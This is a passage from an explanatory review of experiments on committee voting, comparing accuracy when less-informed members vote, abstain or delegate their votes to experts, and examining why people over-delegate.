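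| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

The last two rows distinguish the explanations most clearly. If uninformed people had backed the more likely jar, they would have voted for A. Most of those who voted chose B, and they did so more often when the computer cast more votes for A.

Groups had an average of 5.25 uninformed members. When A and B were equally likely, these members together cast about 1.9 more votes for B than for A if the computer added two votes for A, and about 3.8 more if it added four. They cancelled nearly all of the partisan lead, although they had no way to agree on who would vote and who would abstain. When A was more likely, they cancelled only about 1.3 of the two added votes and 2.9 of the four.

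Members of these groups did not know which colleagues were informed, or whether any were. About 13% of the time, all seven were uninformed. Members of a standing committee usually know more about one another.

### Leaving the decision to a better-informed colleague

In *Let the Experts Decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2008) studied committees of three. Members knew how many of them had the better signals and how precise each kind of signal was, but nobody was certain of the state. In two of the five treatments, all three members had equally precise signals, with a precision of 0.65 in one treatment and 0.79 in the other. The table shows how accurate committees would be under two voting patterns in the other three treatments.

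| Precisions | Everyone votes | Only the best-informed vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.65, 0.65 | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 91.2% | 83.0% |

In the first of these committees, both nonexperts must abstain to reach the better equilibrium. Morton and Tyran found that groups largely did so.

The same deference did harm in the second committee, where everyone should vote. *Corruption in Committees*, which reviews these results, reports that less-informed members abstained about half the time even in such cases. If the two nonexperts each abstained half the time, independently, the committee would be right 83.7% of the time, about six percentage points less than with full participation. Accuracy is lowest, at 81%, when exactly one nonexpert abstains, because the two remaining voters tie whenever they disagree.

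In the third committee, abstention by the least-informed member is not an equilibrium. If the other two disagree, that member's vote would decide the outcome and be right 79% of the time, while abstaining would leave the decision to a coin toss. Morton and Tyran nevertheless report that groups sometimes settled on a non-equilibrium pattern resembling abstention in favour of experts. They suggest that people follow a norm of letting the experts decide, whether or not it improves the decision.

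### Delegating to an expert of known precision

Mooers and colleagues tested how people behave when they can give their vote to an expert. Their first experiment had two designs with 150 participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Each group had to work out whether a green or a purple box contained a prize. Every member received a message naming one of the colours and learned the probability that it was right. That probability was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for nonexperts, who did not see one another's probabilities.

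As in the paper's calculations, groups had five members with one expert or 15 members with three. Nonexperts could delegate in some treatments and abstain in others, but never both. Experts always had to vote. The computer reassigned roles each round, and participants learned afterwards where the prize was and how the votes were split.

The two designs differ mainly in how they establish what would have happened if everyone had voted. In the first, participants who delegated or abstained never said which box they favoured, so Mooers and colleagues had to simulate their votes. In the second, the computer could require everyone to vote, so participants who delegated or abstained also chose a box in case they had to vote.

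In both designs, nonexperts delegated two to three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium, but abstained about as often as predicted. The regression estimates imply that they delegated roughly 53% of the time in groups of five in the first design and 80% in the second. The corresponding abstention rates were roughly 35% and 43%.

Participants delegated less when their own signal was more reliable. About half of them always followed a cutoff rule, voting when their signal's reliability was above some level and delegating or abstaining when it was below. In the last ten rounds of each treatment, at least 80% followed such a rule. However, participants set the cutoff for delegation too high, so they delegated too often.

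A group of five also has an equilibrium in which every nonexpert delegates, but few participants seemed to be aiming for it. Only three of 60 in the first design and four of 30 in the second delegated every time. That equilibrium does not exist in groups of 15, where participants also delegated too often.

### How much delegation is too much

In a group of five, once two nonexperts delegate to the expert, the expert holds three of the five votes and the other signals no longer affect the outcome. This happens in 20% of decisions if each nonexpert delegates at the equilibrium rate of about 21%, and in 97% if each delegates 80% of the time.

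If all four nonexperts use the same cutoff, delegation makes the group more accurate than voting by everyone only when the cutoff is below about 0.603, meaning each nonexpert delegates less than about 51% of the time. Abstention helps at any cutoff up to about 0.63, where each nonexpert abstains about 65% of the time. Participants abstained at rates well below the 65% limit, but they delegated at rates just above the 51% limit in the first design and far above it in the second.

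This mistake reduces accuracy only slightly in a group of five. With a common cutoff and a delegation rate of 80%, the group would be right 70.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everyone voted. Even if everyone delegated, accuracy could not fall below the expert's 70%. Groups of 15 can lose more accuracy, because delegation discards the evidence of up to 12 nonexperts.

### Comparing only the decisions that differ

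Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than voting by everyone in three of the four combinations of design and group size. Abstention matched or slightly outperformed voting by everyone in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Differences this small are hard to detect because the rules usually lead to the same decision. Delegation led to the same decision as voting by everyone in more than 70% of cases, and abstention did so in more than 84%. Because these cases can't show which rule is better, Mooers and colleagues looked only at cases where two rules led to different decisions. There were two options, so exactly one of the rules was right in each of these cases.

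The experiment produced too few disagreements between the rules to compare them directly, so the researchers used bootstrapping, which resamples existing data. They drew participants at random, allowing repeats, and formed new groups from those participants' choices. They simulated the whole experiment 100,000 times this way and checked each time which rule was right in more of the disagreements.

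Voting by everyone beat delegation in 70% of the repetitions with groups of five and in 67% of those with groups of 15, but it beat abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively. The 70% figure is an average of 85% in the first design and 55% in the second.

In groups of five, the most common result was that voting by everyone was right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. Since the rules disagreed in about a quarter of decisions, overall accuracy differed by about two percentage points. In their introduction, Mooers and colleagues write as if voting by everyone were right in more than two thirds of the disagreements, but that figure refers to repetitions of the experiment.

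Resampling also cannot make up for a small number of participants. Delegation did better in about three out of ten repetitions, so the first experiment gives only weak evidence that delegation did harm. It gives stronger evidence that people delegate too much, because that result is based on thousands of individual choices and appeared in both designs.

### A task without stated probabilities

Seeing reliability figures on the screen might have encouraged participants to delegate. A participant who reads that her message is 55% reliable and the expert's is 70% reliable may compare the two numbers and consider nothing else. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which nobody knew how reliable anyone's message was, including their own.

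The researchers recruited 550 people online and repeatedly showed them 300 moving dots for one second. Most dots moved at random, but a few moved together to the left or right, and participants had to say which. The share that moved together was 5% for groups of 5 and 15, and 3% for a group of 125. After a training phase, each person completed 120 tasks in which they first gave their own answer and then decided whether to vote. Half the participants could delegate instead of voting, and the rest could abstain. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best results over the previous 40 tasks.

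Participants delegated about half the time and abstained a little over a quarter. Delegation was more than twice as common as abstention in groups of five and 60% more common in groups of 15. Mooers and colleagues did not know what participants believed during each task, so they could not calculate an equilibrium and therefore could not say how much delegation would have been right. They could still compare the accuracy of the decisions.

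| Repetitions in which voting by everyone did better | Than delegation | Than abstention |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, groups of 5 | 70% | 44% |
| First experiment, groups of 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Second experiment, groups of 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Second experiment, groups of 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Second experiment, group of 125 | 95% | 48% |

The evidence against delegation is stronger here than in the first experiment, partly because each rule had many more decisions to compare, with 1,440 in groups of five and 720 in groups of 15. The result for 125 people comes from only one group under each rule.

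At the end, participants estimated how often they and the experts had been right. In the groups of five and 15, their average estimate for themselves was 58%, close to the actual 59%, but they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, compared with an actual 63%. In the group of 125, they overestimated the experts by more, at 70% compared with 59%. Mooers and colleagues attribute this error to regression to the mean. Some people reached the top fifth partly by luck, and their later results were closer to average.

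Overestimating the experts' precision can justify some delegation, but not delegation by half the nonexperts. Nonexperts in the smaller groups were right 58% of the time on average. An expert with a precision of 0.63 should get about 1.6 times a nonexpert's weight, so a group of five does best with one vote each. If the expert's precision were 0.71, the ratio would be about 2.8, and the group would do best if one of the four nonexperts delegated.

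Even so, some people should have delegated. With 5% of the dots moving together, 9% of participants were wrong more often than right over all 120 tasks. But accuracy hardly predicted who delegated, so, unlike in the theoretical model, the votes given to experts did not come mainly from the least accurate participants.

### Why people delegate too much

One of several explanations Mooers and colleagues consider is that people may feel that abstaining is cowardly but delegating to someone knowledgeable is not. This could explain why people prefer delegation to abstention, but it predicts too little abstention, not the excessive delegation that needs explaining.

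Participants may also have distrusted the other nonexperts. Someone who thinks too many poorly informed people are voting has a reason to delegate, because this gives the expert more votes. In the first experiment, however, participants regularly learned how many others had delegated, and this had almost no effect on what they did in the next round.

Mooers and colleagues favour the explanation that people overlook the accuracy lost by concentrating votes. A nonexpert with a precision of 0.65 may compare it with the expert's 0.7 and delegate. Delegating would be right if the two were deciding alone, but the comparison ignores the other members, who may be delegating too. People considering abstention think instead about who will decide in their place, and abstaining never gives anyone a second vote.

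Choices by well-informed nonexperts support this idea. Among those with a precision of at least 0.65 in the first experiment, 37% delegated in groups of five, while only 9% abstained when that was the option. In groups of 15, the figures were 27% and 13%. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because in groups of five these participants delegated about 15% of the time in the first design and 60% in the second.

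Morton and Tyran's results suggest that the problem also arises with abstention. Less-informed members in their experiment could abstain but not delegate, and they still left the decision to experts too often. They knew the precision of every signal in the committee, so they could compare themselves with the expert as easily as Mooers and colleagues' delegators could. In Mooers and colleagues' first experiment, the best rate of abstention was about 40%, so people generally inclined to leave decisions to experts could have come close to it without working out when abstention helps. Abstention might look less successful in a committee where everybody ought to vote.

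### Delegating to acquaintances

The experiments of Berinsky and colleagues, as Mooers and colleagues describe them, give a more favourable picture of how people choose delegates. Groups of people who knew one another voted on the answers to general-knowledge questions, and each person could pick another member as a delegate. The results suggested that votes moved from less to more competent people without a few members ending up with too many, but the number of observations was small. Delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers than voting by everyone.

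These findings are compatible with those of Mooers and colleagues, because people can be good at choosing delegates and still delegate too often. Berinsky and colleagues tested whether people can find a competent delegate for themselves, and whether their delegations have the features that prevent harm in large groups. Mooers and colleagues told participants who the experts were, then measured how often they delegated and how the group's accuracy changed.

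Some organisations have used liquid democracy outside the laboratory. Mooers and colleagues mention the Swedish and German Pirate parties, a three-year trial at Google on minor internal decisions, and decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies that keep their records on blockchains. Several of these online bodies control billions of dollars. Researchers can use such cases to measure how often people delegate and how concentrated votes become, but accuracy is much harder to measure when nobody knows which option was correct.

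### When one expert outweighs everyone else

Dhillon and colleagues' strongest case concerns committees in which one known expert outweighs all the other truth-seeking members together. Neither of Mooers and colleagues' experiments tests such a committee. An expert of precision 0.7 does not outweigh four nonexperts who average 0.6. Even perfect use of delegation could raise that group's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit.

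Excessive delegation would also matter much less with a better expert. If the expert in the group of five had a precision of 0.9, the group would do about as well with every nonexpert delegating as it would in the best equilibrium.

Morton and Tyran's committee with precisions of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.65 has an expert who outweighs the others, but its members could abstain but not delegate. Most groups still left the decision to the expert. Delegation might have helped the other groups, since only one nonexpert would have had to delegate, whereas both had to abstain.
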